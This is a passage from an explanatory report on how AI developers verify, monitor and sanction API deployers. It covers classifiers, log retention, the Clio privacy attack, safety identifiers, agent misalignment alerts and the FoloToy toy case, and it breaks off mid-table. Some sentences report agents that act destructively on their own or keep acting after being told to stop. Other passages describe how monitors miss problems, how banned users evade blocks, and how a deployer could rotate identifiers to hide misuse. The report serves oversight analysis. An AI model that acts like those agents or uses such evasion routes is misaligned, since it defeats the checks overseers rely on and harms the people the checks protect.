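Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published its report on 29 October. Anthropic's published rules don't exclude anyone for their citizenship. A user in Georgia posted a letter attributed to Anthropic's security team, which said that automated systems had found many signals of policy violations and that staff had confirmed the finding. The letter didn't specify the violation, and nobody has independently verified that it is genuine, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026).

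The evidence that Russian passports caused the bans is weak. UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* reports that some people passed verification with Russian driving licences, and Meduza found people who had passed with Chinese passports. Yuri Brisov, a lawyer who spoke to Kommersant, thinks Russians are indirect victims of a wider campaign against irregular accounts, because many of them have to use VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and unofficial payment schemes. Anthropic's rule about employees could explain other cases, since someone who lives in Tbilisi and works remotely for a Moscow company isn't allowed to use Claude. The place where someone first opened the account could also explain some bans, since the earlier version of Anthropic's help page listed it as a possible reason.

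None of these explanations obviously fits the man in New Zealand, at least as he tells it. People who pass a check have little reason to post about it, so we can't tell from the complaints how often Russians fail. Anthropic could clear up much of this uncertainty by telling banned users which rule they broke. It might hesitate because a precise reason helps people trying to evade the checks, but "you opened this account from an unsupported country" would help them very little.

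The national security argument for the ownership rule is also weaker here. Anthropic's concern was that governments can put pressure on companies under their control. That concern doesn't apply in the same way to a Russian who has emigrated and works for a New Zealand firm. If the checks do exclude people like him, Anthropic hasn't explained why.

### The burden on small firms

Large companies have staff to handle verification and an account manager to call when it fails. In *Organization verification "Identity rejected" after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a solo developer described being rejected on the first attempt, with no option to retry, even though their details matched. OpenAI doesn't manually override results or explain individual decisions. The rejected developer keeps whatever access they already had.

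The limit of one verification per person is awkward for small firms too. A freelancer who sets up accounts for five clients can verify only one of them, and a founder who verifies her first company can't verify her second.

The upper tiers favour established organisations more openly. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red. GPT-Rosalind requires a business agreement, except for laboratories at US universities, whose special plan doesn't include the API. The hardware key is also a risk for someone without an IT department, because a member who loses every way of signing in and the recovery keys may lose the account permanently.

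OpenAI has responded with financial help, including $10 million in API credits that it committed to cyber defence in February. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites applications from nonprofits, critical infrastructure organisations and volunteers who maintain open-source software. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announces sponsored access for trusted developers of biological defences. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* mentions special prices for security keys. These offers help with cost, but credits are no use to developers who can't pass verification.

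### What a verified name leaves out

Verification identifies the account holder but not everyone who uses the model through the account. The tutoring company's registration papers and its founder's passport don't identify its pupils. Even an internal tier has this gap. If OpenAI approves a security firm with 40 employees for Daybreak Red, the firm's administrator decides which of the 40 may use it, so OpenAI relies on the firm to check its staff.

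People other than the verified customer can use an account through a stolen key or a relay reseller, which forwards strangers' requests through accounts it controls. Banning an account doesn't always stop the person who used it. Roman Dushkin, who runs a Russian technology company, told Kommersant that one of his employees was blocked from Claude, registered a new account and carried on working. Dushkin's own account still worked, and he thought this might be because he had never submitted any documents.

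Verification also doesn't show how a customer will behave afterward. A security researcher with a clean record and a hardware key can later attack a system she has no permission to test. OpenAI would know whom to pursue, but only if someone noticed the attack.

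## Monitoring how the model is used

After verifying a customer, a developer still has to notice when the customer, or someone using its account, does something forbidden. People can't do most of this work, because even at ten seconds each, reviewing the tutoring company's 3 million monthly requests would keep about 50 people busy full time.

Before today's chatbots existed, Javadi, Cobbe, Norval, Singh and colleagues proposed in 2020 and 2021 that companies selling AI services, such as face recognition, search their customers' traffic for patterns that warrant investigation as possible misuse. Developers now do this routinely, in several stages.

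### From a request to an investigation

If a pupil asks the tutor how to make fertiliser explode, a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, scores the question and often the answer too. Google's *Abuse monitoring* lists harassment and dangerous content among the categories Google scans for.

If the score is high enough, the developer can block the request at once or take a milder step. For example, when someone asks Claude Fable 5 about certain topics in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Anthropic can pass the question to another of its models, Opus 4.8. A student who asks an innocent question about toxins then probably still gets an answer. Anthropic expected to redirect questions this way in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*.

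The request next goes into a log. OpenAI's monitoring logs can contain the prompt, the answer and the classifier's results. The developer can later examine the stored requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of one prompt, hoping one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns also tend to show up only across many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes the same argument and adds a case where no user means harm, in which an AI agent keeps acting after someone has told it to stop.

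Human review is the last step. If a project repeatedly looks suspicious, Google may assign it to staff, who confirm or correct the classifier's judgment. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations from its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automatic flag, and a log they can't alter records each access.

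For traffic under zero data retention, OpenAI's existing safety systems assess each interaction separately because they have no stored requests to compare it with.

### How long the evidence lasts

Retention periods depend on the developer, the model and how the customer accesses it. The table shows them as of early December 2026, based on OpenAI's guide to API data, Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Google's page on the Gemini API, and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

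| Route | What the provider keeps for monitoring | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts, answers and classifier results | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| Claude API, most models | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days |
| Claude API, Fable and Mythos models | Prompts and answers | 30 days |
| Claude API, flagged content | Prompts and answers; classifier scores | Up to 2 years; scores up to 7 years |
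| Gemini API | Prompts, added context and answers | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Only prompts that need investigation | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and Mythos, GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days |

Anthropic's two pages differ slightly on data retention for its ordinary models. On the older page, Anthropic promises deletion within 30 days, while on the newer one it says it doesn't keep conversation content by default. But the newer page also lists 30-day retention as the standard setting, so a deployer should probably assume that its text may be kept for 30 days.

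Google Cloud's rules also depend on the contract. Customers who accepted its online terms are subject to the 90-day rule, but those with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. Google could therefore have no prompts to review from a large school publisher with such an agreement, but might have some from a start-up that sent the same prompts.

These periods are short compared with the time people take to complain. If a parent reports in May that the tutor gave a child dangerous advice in February, the developer has normally deleted the conversation. The developer keeps conversations longer if a classifier flagged them, so it may still have a copy, but in that case it already had a chance to notice the problem.

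### Why most flags are false alarms

Harmful requests are rare, so even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 30 of the tutoring company's 3 million monthly requests are seriously harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of them. Its *false positive rate* is 0.1%, meaning it wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand.

It flags 27 of the 30 harmful requests and about 3,000 of the 2,999,970 harmless ones. Its *precision*, the share of flagged requests that are real violations, is therefore 27 out of 3,027, or 0.9%.

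In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and *f* its false positive rate, then:

precision = (*p* × *r*) / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is one in 100,000. Catching all 30 harmful requests would raise precision to only 1%. Halving the false positive rate would nearly double the current precision.

Now add a second check to the flagged requests. It keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves about 24 real cases and 30 harmless ones, so precision rises to about 45%. With two checks, the formula becomes:

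precision = (*p* × *r*₁ × *r*₂) / (*p* × *r*₁ × *r*₂ + (1 − *p*) × *f*₁ × *f*₂)

With the second check, the developer misses about six of the 30 harmful requests instead of three. But at three minutes per flag, the check cuts review time for this one customer from about 150 hours a month to less than three.

Multiplying the rates like this assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. The second check must be no more likely to flag a harmless question that the first flagged than any other harmless question, and the same must hold for harmful requests. This assumption is optimistic if both checks read the same words, since a chemistry question that triggers one may well trigger the other. If the second check kept 20% of the harmless flags instead of 1%, about 600 would remain, and precision would be 4%. A second check therefore helps most if it uses different information, such as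 the company's standing instructions or the pupil's earlier questions.

Grouping requests by pupil can help even more. Suppose two pupils sent all 30 harmful requests, 15 each, and the other 200,000 or so pupils each sent 15 harmless ones. The classifier would flag about 13 or 14 requests from each of the two offenders. About 21 of the other pupils would get two false flags by chance, and probably none would get three. Reviewing only pupils with three or more flags would therefore find both offenders and hardly anyone else.

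In practice, false alarms would cluster more than that, because a pupil taking a chemistry course keeps asking about chemicals. The developer also needs safety identifiers, or some other way to tell pupils apart. Still, the example shows why developers value stored data so highly.

False alarms also affect privacy. If Anthropic kept every flagged request from the tutoring company for the full two years, the first classifier alone would leave it with about 72,000 harmless questions from pupils at any given time.

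### Summaries that hide individual conversations

A classifier finds only the kinds of misuse that somebody has defined in advance. To find the others, Anthropic built a system that summarises what people use Claude for without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
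2. Software groups similar descriptions together and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations.
3. A model gives each remaining group a title and a summary, again without private details.
4. A final check removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

With Clio, an analyst might see that a group of conversations about debugging code has grown, without seeing anybody's code. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81.

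Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations in several languages, whose topics they already knew. Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Invented conversations are probably tidier than real ones, so Clio could be less accurate on real ones. They also tested privacy on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final groups.

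That test measured accidental leaks. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) examined what a determined attacker could learn. Using their own copy of Clio and invented medical chats, the researchers recovered a person's illness in up to 65% of cases when they already knew the person's age, gender and one symptom. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and described mitigations it was exploring. It later reported that outside testers could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that those tests didn't consider an attacker like theirs. Clio seems to protect people well against a curious analyst, but its protection against someone who targets them is less certain.

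For tracing deployers, the original study has a more basic limit. It excluded all business customers, including everyone who used the API.

### What developers have published about API use

Anthropic began to fill that gap in September 2025, when its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, first covered a large share of Anthropic's API traffic. The report classified 77% of business uses on the API as automation, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Automation means handing a task to Claude instead of working on it with Claude. Coding was prominent in both. Office and administrative work was more common on the API, while education and writing were more common in chat.

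The method has since changed. For its January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer fixed questions about anonymised chat and API transcripts from November 2025. The questions covered, for example, how much autonomy Claude had, whether it succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, study or personal.

According to The Decoder, the next report used one million conversations from Claude.ai and the API in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) found that coding was moving from chat to automated work through the API. Yet the share of API use classified as automation fell sharply, which PPC Land attributed to a change in how workflows are classified. The 77% figure is therefore a poor guide to API use today. In June, Anthropic (2026) raised its sampling rate, added a classifier for what each conversation produced, and began publishing more detailed API results, aggregated by month.

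Anthropic can analyse deployers' traffic because it reserves the right, on its retention page, to anonymise an organisation's data for research or statistics if the contract permits it, and to keep the data longer for that purpose.

These reports partly show what people use a model for, but almost nothing about who uses it. The tutoring company's requests would be counted only in a total for education. This is deliberate, as Anthropic promises that Clio's insights never include analysis of a specific customer's behaviour. A regulator couldn't use the published numbers to find out how many AI tutors run on Claude, or which ones.

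### What monitoring has caught

Some of the clearest successes in monitoring come from looking at many conversations together. Using Clio, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam designed to rank highly in search engines. The individual conversations gave little sign of the network. Anthropic investigated and banned it.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November it described an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that by September 2026 the company was seeing misuse ranging from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some involving agents that acted destructively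 on their own.

Some of those cases involved credentials stolen from business customers. The verified name on such an account belongs to the victim, so a change in traffic may be the only sign that somebody else is using it. For instance, a tutoring company's key might suddenly be used for requests about breaking into hospital networks.

It is hard to judge from such reports how well monitoring works. Developers can't count the campaigns they missed, and a rise in reported cases could mean more misuse or better detection. Developers also publish few totals. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a review by Pratt and Tanjaya for Partnership on AI, found that companies offering restricted access to their models monitor for violations, but it found little evidence that they share summaries of the results.

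### Alerts about agents that misread instructions

The monitoring described so far targets misuse by people. In 2026 OpenAI also began to monitor whether agents built on its models follow their users' instructions. An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, for example by editing files or sending messages, often with nobody watching each step.

Suppose the tutoring company asks an agent to delete the accounts of pupils who have left. The agent misunderstands and starts deleting everyone who hasn't logged in for a week. No user has broken a rule, so a check for misuse would find nothing. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. The system concentrates on tasks where a misunderstanding would be harmful, such as handling sensitive data or making destructive changes.

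When the system finds a possible problem, it can stop the conversation, and the company's software receives an error with a specific code. The software should then send the agent no further actions, preserve its records, and show the problem to whoever is responsible for the task. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, the company can't resume a conversation on the API once the system has stopped it. The article describes the system as covering OpenAI's Astra models.

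The company can also set up a webhook, an automatic message to its own server, for each API project. The message contains only an alert number. The company's server uses a key with the right permission to fetch the alert, which gives a category of concern and the identifiers of the request and the response. The company can look these up in its own records to see which pupils' accounts the agent accessed. If it did not save the identifiers, it will struggle to work out what the alert refers to.

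OpenAI acknowledges that the review runs asynchronously, alongside the agent's work, and may finish after the agent has acted. By then, some of the accounts may already have been deleted, and stopping the agent doesn't restore them. The system may stop the agent, only send an alert, or not apply at all, depending on how the deployer's software connects to the model. It can also miss problems and flag legitimate work, so OpenAI tells deployers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

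The alerts also omit information, and OpenAI warns that they aren't a complete audit history. The reason field can be empty, including for customers with zero data retention. A note that OpenAI paused a request means only that OpenAI registered a block, so the deployer has to check whether the agent actually stopped.

OpenAI has also monitored its own coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts over five months and tens of millions of coding sessions. Many of these alerts came from deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 sessions, which suggests that staff could review every alert. The alert count doesn't measure how many problems the system missed.

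In this kind of monitoring, the developer tells the deployer what the deployer's own agent may have done. Information usually flows the other way, although developers' contracts rarely require deployers to report what their users do.

### Records that deployers keep themselves

Deployers need good records to use such alerts and to answer complaints that arrive after the developer has deleted its logs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a standard way to keep these records. Its audit trails are dated lists of events that cover technical changes and the human decisions behind them.

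In the tutoring company's case, the trail would record:

- which base model it chose, in which version, and under what licence or usage policy
- which data it used for fine-tuning, and who approved that data
- how it tested the tutor before launch
- when it changed the standing instructions or the filters
- who authorised each change, and any exceptions they allowed
- incidents, and what the company did about them

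Suppose a parent complains in May about an answer the tutor gave in February. With a trail, the company could look up which version of the tutor was live that day, what its instructions were and who had approved them. Without one, it would have to piece this together from emails and old configuration files. Ojewale and colleagues think many organisations are in that position today.

A trail is useful as evidence only if nobody can rewrite it undetected. Ojewale and colleagues therefore link the entries with *hashes*, short codes computed from each entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes an entry, its hash no longer matches, and the mismatch shows where the record was altered.

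This catches a careless edit, but a company that controls the whole file could change the February entry and recompute every later hash. Ojewale and colleagues suggest stronger versions in which each writer signs its entries or an outside service timestamps the trail. A regulator would have good reason to ask for one of these.

They also suggest a way for companies to connect their trails without sharing everything. The developer could publish a signed reference to an entry, along with a few harmless details such as the model version. The tutoring company could cite that reference in its own trail, and an auditor could confirm that the two match without seeing the developer's training data.

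For individual requests, the trail can store a hash instead of the pupil's words to protect privacy. If a parent produces a transcript, the company can check whether it matches the hash, but it can't recover what the tutor said from the hash alone. For that, the company would need a fuller log elsewhere, with stricter controls on who may read it.

Ojewale and colleagues have built a small open-source version to show that the idea is practical. They acknowledge that a trail records the order of events but not their causes, that a busy service could produce millions of entries, and that logs could be used to watch workers or users. Nobody has yet shown that such trails would help auditors investigate better, or that keeping them would change how companies behave.

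### Who should let outsiders see the logs

Neither developers nor deployers can easily provide, on their own, the data that researchers and regulators need to study how people use AI products. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest that deployers may be well placed to collect this data, while developers may be better placed to combine and publish it. But privacy rules or fear of competitors may prevent deployers from sharing their data, and developers may lack data about what happens inside the application. Pratt and Tanjaya warn that without agreed responsibilities, each organisation can blame another.

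Reuel and colleagues, in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, treat it as unsettled who should provide access to such logs. A researcher studying AI tutors could ask the tutoring company, which knows each pupil's age and course, but would then have to negotiate separately with every other tutoring company. Asking the developer would be quicker, but the developer may not be able to tell a pupil from a teacher and has no agreement with the pupils.

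In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run studies with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic, Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received results from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations. Anthropic paid for the analysis and manually reviewed every group of conversations before sharing the results.

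This was a real step towards independent research because the outsiders chose the questions, but they still depended on Anthropic's sample and tool. Situational Intelligence's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Anka Reuel, who complained in August 2026 about companies' own usage reports: "there is no independent source to corroborate it". The pilot included no data from API customers, so it did not resolve that complaint for deployers' products.

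## Attributing requests to end users and acting on violations

When a developer finds a violation, it has to decide whether to act against the end user or the deployer. Safety identifiers, which are codes that stand for individual end users, let the developer refuse one pupil's requests, for example, without cutting off the tutoring company the pupil uses.

### A code for each pupil

The tutoring company creates a code for each pupil and stores it beside the pupil's login. Its server attaches the code to every request from that pupil, and the developer logs the code. When a classifier flags a request, the developer can check other requests with the same code, then block the code or report it to the company, which looks up the pupil.

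OpenAI's safety identifier replaced an earlier field called "user", according to its *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*. If someone tries a product without logging in, the deployer can send a session ID instead, though the same person may then get a new code on the next visit. Codes don't carry over between OpenAI's interfaces. If the tutoring company adds spoken lessons, it has to send the code separately for those lessons, or OpenAI can't tell which pupil was speaking.

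Many deployers reach models through a gateway, a service that passes requests to several developers' models. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that the company's gateway forwards the code to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, using whichever field each provides. The gateway also forwards the code when a cloud company hosts an OpenAI or Anthropic model, but the code may then reach only the host and not the developer.

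OpenAI now only recommends these codes, so a deployer can leave them out without breaking a rule. This is a little odd, because the monitoring that replaced prior approval is much weaker without them. OpenAI could require codes only from products that have individual users to identify, which would exempt products such as a program that sorts invoices overnight.

### Who can work out whose code it is

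The code for a pupil called Maya shouldn't reveal her identity to the developer. OpenAI and Vercel therefore advise deployers to hash a username or email address before sending it. The same input always produces the same hash, and nobody can practically reverse the calculation.

Unfortunately, anyone who has Maya's address can hash it and check whether the result matches the code. An ordinary laptop can compute millions of common hashes a second, so someone with a list of all 200,000 pupils' addresses could identify every pupil almost at once. Schools often build addresses from pupils' names, so someone could also guess the addresses without getting a list from the tutoring company.

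The company can prevent this by generating a long random key, keeping it on its own server, and including it in each calculation:

plain code = H(address)

keyed code = HMAC(key, address)

Here H is an ordinary hash function, and HMAC is a standard way of combining a hash with a secret key. Someone who knows Maya's address but not the key can't compute her code. If the key is 256 random bits, there are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, far too many to try.

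| Code the company sends | What links it to Maya | Who can identify her from it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hash of her address | Her address, or a list that includes it | The company, the developer, or anyone else with the code and such a list |
| Hash of her address with a secret key | Her address and the key | The company, or someone who obtains its key |
| Random code | The company's table of codes and pupils | The company, or someone who obtains its table |

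Neither OpenAI's nor Vercel's instructions mention a secret key, although Vercel also suggests random codes. OpenAI asks for hashes so that it doesn't receive identifying information, so it presumably doesn't want to reverse them. But a deployer can't verify that, and a thief who copied the developer's logs might try to. For a product used by children, a keyed hash or a random code seems clearly better and takes almost no extra work.

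Unlike hashes made with a separate key for each company, plain hashes can help the developer trace a user across companies. Suppose Maya uses the same address for the tutor and for another company's homework app. If both companies hash it the same way, the developer receives the same code from both and could notice if she moved from one to the other after a block. But the developer could also follow every innocent pupil between products, and separate keys prevent both kinds of tracking.

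A keyed hash has to stay stable to be useful, because if the company changes its key, every pupil gets a new code and the developer's blocks no longer apply to anyone. No kind of code hides what pupils type, so a pupil can still identify herself by pasting in an essay with her name at the top.

### Delays, blocks and warnings

OpenAI describes four sanctions in its guide to the checks it introduced with GPT-5. The first two affect one user and the others affect the whole organisation:

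1. OpenAI delays the start of an answer to a user who may be breaking the rules while it runs further checks. If the request fails them, the user gets no answer.
2. If OpenAI is highly confident that a user broke the rules, it blocks that user's identifier. The deployer's software receives an error whenever it sends the code again.
3. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends the organisation a warning email.
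4. If such requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

Not every case has to go through all four. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* says the company considers legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations. The guide also says the criteria may change. It currently mentions blocking identifiers only for risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so a pupil who uses the tutor to write phishing emails might not trigger such a block.

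The 20 pupils who each send 15 forbidden requests a month might be asking about dangerous chemistry. If the company sends codes, OpenAI can see that the requests come from 20 users and block them, while the other 199,980 keep access to their tutor. The company can route OpenAI's notices about a code to its own support staff, who can look up the pupil and perhaps talk to the school.

The company also has to stop blocked pupils from opening new accounts. This is fairly easy if schools issue the logins, but if anyone can register with an email address, a blocked pupil can return within minutes. OpenAI suggests that deployers can reduce misuse by asking for a credit card or an ID card, but this is not very practical when the user is a ten-year-old.

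Without codes, the company gets an email and usually a week to fix the problem. In that week its pupils send about 700,000 requests, of which about 70 are forbidden. Unlike OpenAI, the company can check its own logs to see which pupil sent each request. It could screen the logs with a classifier, group the flags by pupil and close 20 accounts. But if it kept no logs, or the email went to a founder on holiday, it could easily lose access to the model.

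Developers had this problem before safety identifiers existed. In *API Policy Violation Warning*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer whose app had thousands of users described receiving a warning about the account. The developer planned to screen inputs and ban repeat offenders, but thought this might take more than 14 days and feared losing several fine-tuned models. Another member suggested sending the old "user" field with each request.

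Codes don't fully protect deployers. OpenAI reminds them that a whole organisation can still lose its access after repeated violations, but its guide doesn't specify how many blocked users that would take.

### The teddy bear that talked about knives

Sometimes the product itself is the problem. FoloToy, a company in Singapore, sold a $99 teddy bear called Kumma that talked to children using OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, tested the bear and two other AI toys. (A fourth wouldn't stay online.)

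The bear, which ran on GPT-4o, told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches. In longer conversations, some lasting up to an hour, it explained sexual practices in detail and brought up others that the testers hadn't mentioned. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a child was unlikely to ask the same questions, but they were surprised by how readily the bear escalated.

Buyers could also switch the bear to other companies' models, and the step-by-step instructions for lighting a match came from a Mistral model. News reports sometimes confused the models. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* attributes the advice on knives and pills to Mistral's model, whereas the original report attributes it to GPT-4o. The difference matters for tracing because OpenAI had no reason to receive conversations that ran on Mistral's model.

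PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025. The next day it announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025). FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then stopped selling all its products and began a safety audit, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*.

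After a short audit, which it called "a full week of rigorous review", FoloToy began restoring sales on 24 November (Gizmodo, *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back*). In December PIRG reported that the bear no longer explained kinks or how to light matches (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). The product did improve, but it is hard to tell how much was due to the suspension and how much to the publicity. Also in December, two US senators wrote to FoloToy and five other companies to ask about their safeguards (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Press Toy Makers on AI-Powered Toys Exposing Children*).

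Whether OpenAI's ban held is unclear. When sales resumed, FoloToy's web portal offered buyers two versions of GPT-5.1, which Landymore took as a sign that OpenAI had restored access. AFP, citing FoloToy's website, reported that the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by China's ByteDance. Both accounts could be true, since buyers could choose between models. In December, FoloToy's chief executive told NBC News that the company ran partly on GPT-5, while OpenAI insisted that the ban still applied (quoted in *AI toys for kids*, 2025).

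The contradiction persisted into 2026. *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* (Landymore) covers another PIRG report, for which OpenAI again confirmed that it had revoked FoloToy's access. FoloToy may have been lying about its models, or it may have opened an account under another name. The latter is plausible because PIRG's testers had signed up with OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI by giving little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how they would use its models and whether the product was for minors. The testers then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

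OpenAI acted quickly after PIRG published its report, but it was outsiders who exposed the problem, using a $99 toy bear. OpenAI had told PIRG before publication that it monitored its services for violations. In the statements that PIRG and reporters quoted, OpenAI didn't mention having flagged the bear itself. Futurism called OpenAI's approach reactive, which seems fair on this evidence.

Safety identifiers would have been a poor remedy here. If each bear had had its own code, OpenAI could have blocked the bears that talked about sex, but all the others would still have had the same fault. FoloToy was the right target because it had told PIRG that it used its own moderation system instead of OpenAI's filters. Codes could still have helped diagnose the problem. If violations come from a few codes, the deployer probably has some bad users, but if they are spread across hundreds of codes, the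 product itself is probably at fault.

Codes don't help if nobody knows which account a product uses. Alilo, a company in Shenzhen, advertised a toy rabbit as running on GPT-4o mini. OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain, and was investigating. Neither PIRG, which had the rabbit, nor OpenAI, which had the logs, could immediately match the rabbit to its API activity.

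### Warnings without reasons

Deployers who think OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal through a link in its email or through a form. OpenAI asks them to explain why the decision was wrong and warns that a review doesn't guarantee they will get their account back. If an appeal succeeds, OpenAI reverses the sanction.

It is hard to appeal a warning well without knowing what the accusation is. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a software developer described using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to write a feature that exported customers' account records. About a day later, OpenAI sent a warning for cyber abuse. The developer appealed and explained the project, but OpenAI upheld the warning without identifying the prompt or the rule involved. Someone replying on the forum promised to pass on the suggestion of clearer warnings but gave no timeline.

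*Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag* comes from a company that lost its API account and suspected that somebody had stolen one of its keys. The company said that OpenAI had not answered its questions about an earlier warning and had rejected its appeal with a standard reply. If the company was right about the key, it urgently needed to know which requests OpenAI had flagged, because they could have helped it find the leak. A third complaint, *Account Deactivated*, also describes an appeal rejected without an explanation.

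These accounts are one-sided, and a guilty customer could write the same post. People whose appeals succeed also have less reason to complain in public. So the posts don't show how often OpenAI gets it wrong. But the customers all report a lack of explanation, and OpenAI says in its own policy only that it "may" give details and reasons.

OpenAI does have reasons for parts of this system. The GPT-5 checks are meant to stop people from obtaining hazardous information, and waiting for a full investigation could allow harm. Identifiers let OpenAI block individual users instead of whole organisations and give deployers more useful feedback. On the forum, OpenAI declines to discuss particular appeals because they involve private account information.

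None of this explains why the account holder can't learn which request triggered a warning. A detailed explanation could help someone probing the filters, but a request ID and a broad category would reveal much less. OpenAI already provides both in its alerts about misbehaving agents. It could also include them in misuse warnings, perhaps withholding them when it suspects the deployer itself.

A block on an innocent user is harder to put right, because OpenAI "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", according to its guide to the GPT-5 checks. If OpenAI wrongly blocked one pupil in 50,000 each month, four of the tutoring company's pupils would lose the tutor for good each month, or 48 in a year. Pupils would lose far more lessons in total if OpenAI mistakenly cut off the whole company for a single day, so identifiers probably still reduce the overall harm.

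The company could give such a pupil a new code, and the tutor would work again. But OpenAI asks deployers to stop blocked users from returning, and it can't easily distinguish a company that has investigated and cleared a pupil from one that is helping an offender back in. If the pupil shares a login with a brother or a whole class, the block also affects people who did nothing. The company might instead send the pupil's questions to another developer's model, where OpenAI's block doesn't apply. Letting deployers contest a single block and submit their evidence would be better than either workaround.

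### Trusting the company that assigns the codes

All of this assumes that each code always refers to the same single person. The developer can't check this, because only the deployer has the logins.

A dishonest deployer could give a user a new code after every block, or spread one user's requests over many codes. If the 300 forbidden requests each carried a different code, no user would appear to have sent more than one, and the developer would see no pattern. The deployer could also give many people the same code, so that the developer mistakes them for one busy user.

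Developers can check whether the codes fit the usage pattern of real people. The tutoring company should send about 200,000 different codes a month, with an average of 15 requests each. Sending 3 million codes that each appeared once would be suspicious, though an honest product whose visitors don't log in could show much the same pattern. A careful cheat would copy the pattern of a normal product.

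An honest deployer has good reason to send accurate codes, because they help it find users who cause trouble and protect the others. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends linking every upload to a user for similar reasons. Codes therefore work best for deployers that want to catch misuse themselves. If the deployer itself breaks the rules, OpenAI has to act on the whole account and then notice if the deployer comes back under another name.

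## Tracking fine-tuned models from training data to retirement

Safety identifiers help a developer find out who sent a request. With fine-tuned models, finding out which model answered can be just as hard, because each deployer has its own version. The tutoring company's version may explain fractions better than the original but also refuse fewer dangerous requests, though the company never intended that.

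*Lineage* is the record that links a fine-tuned model to its base model, its training data and its owner. With good lineage, someone investigating a bad answer can trace the model ID in a log to the training examples that may have shaped the answer.

### From the training file to the last request

Suppose the company's teachers write 2,000 explanations, and the company uses them to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini on OpenAI's service. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes most of the process. The company uploads a file of examples, each pairing a prompt with a good answer. OpenAI requires at least ten examples and suggests starting with 50. The company then creates a fine-tuning job, specifying the file, the base model and the training method.

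OpenAI screens the training file and stops the job if too many examples break its rules. Otherwise it trains the model, often going through the file several times. After each pass, called an epoch, it saves a usable copy of the model, or *checkpoint*, but keeps only the last three. It then tests the finished model for safety. If the model passes, the deployer can call it using the model's ID.

OpenAI says in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) that it continues to test fine-tuned models automatically after release and monitors how customers use them. A fine-tuned model normally stops working when OpenAI retires its base model.

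A useful lineage record would hold something from every step.

| Step | What the record should hold |
|---|---|
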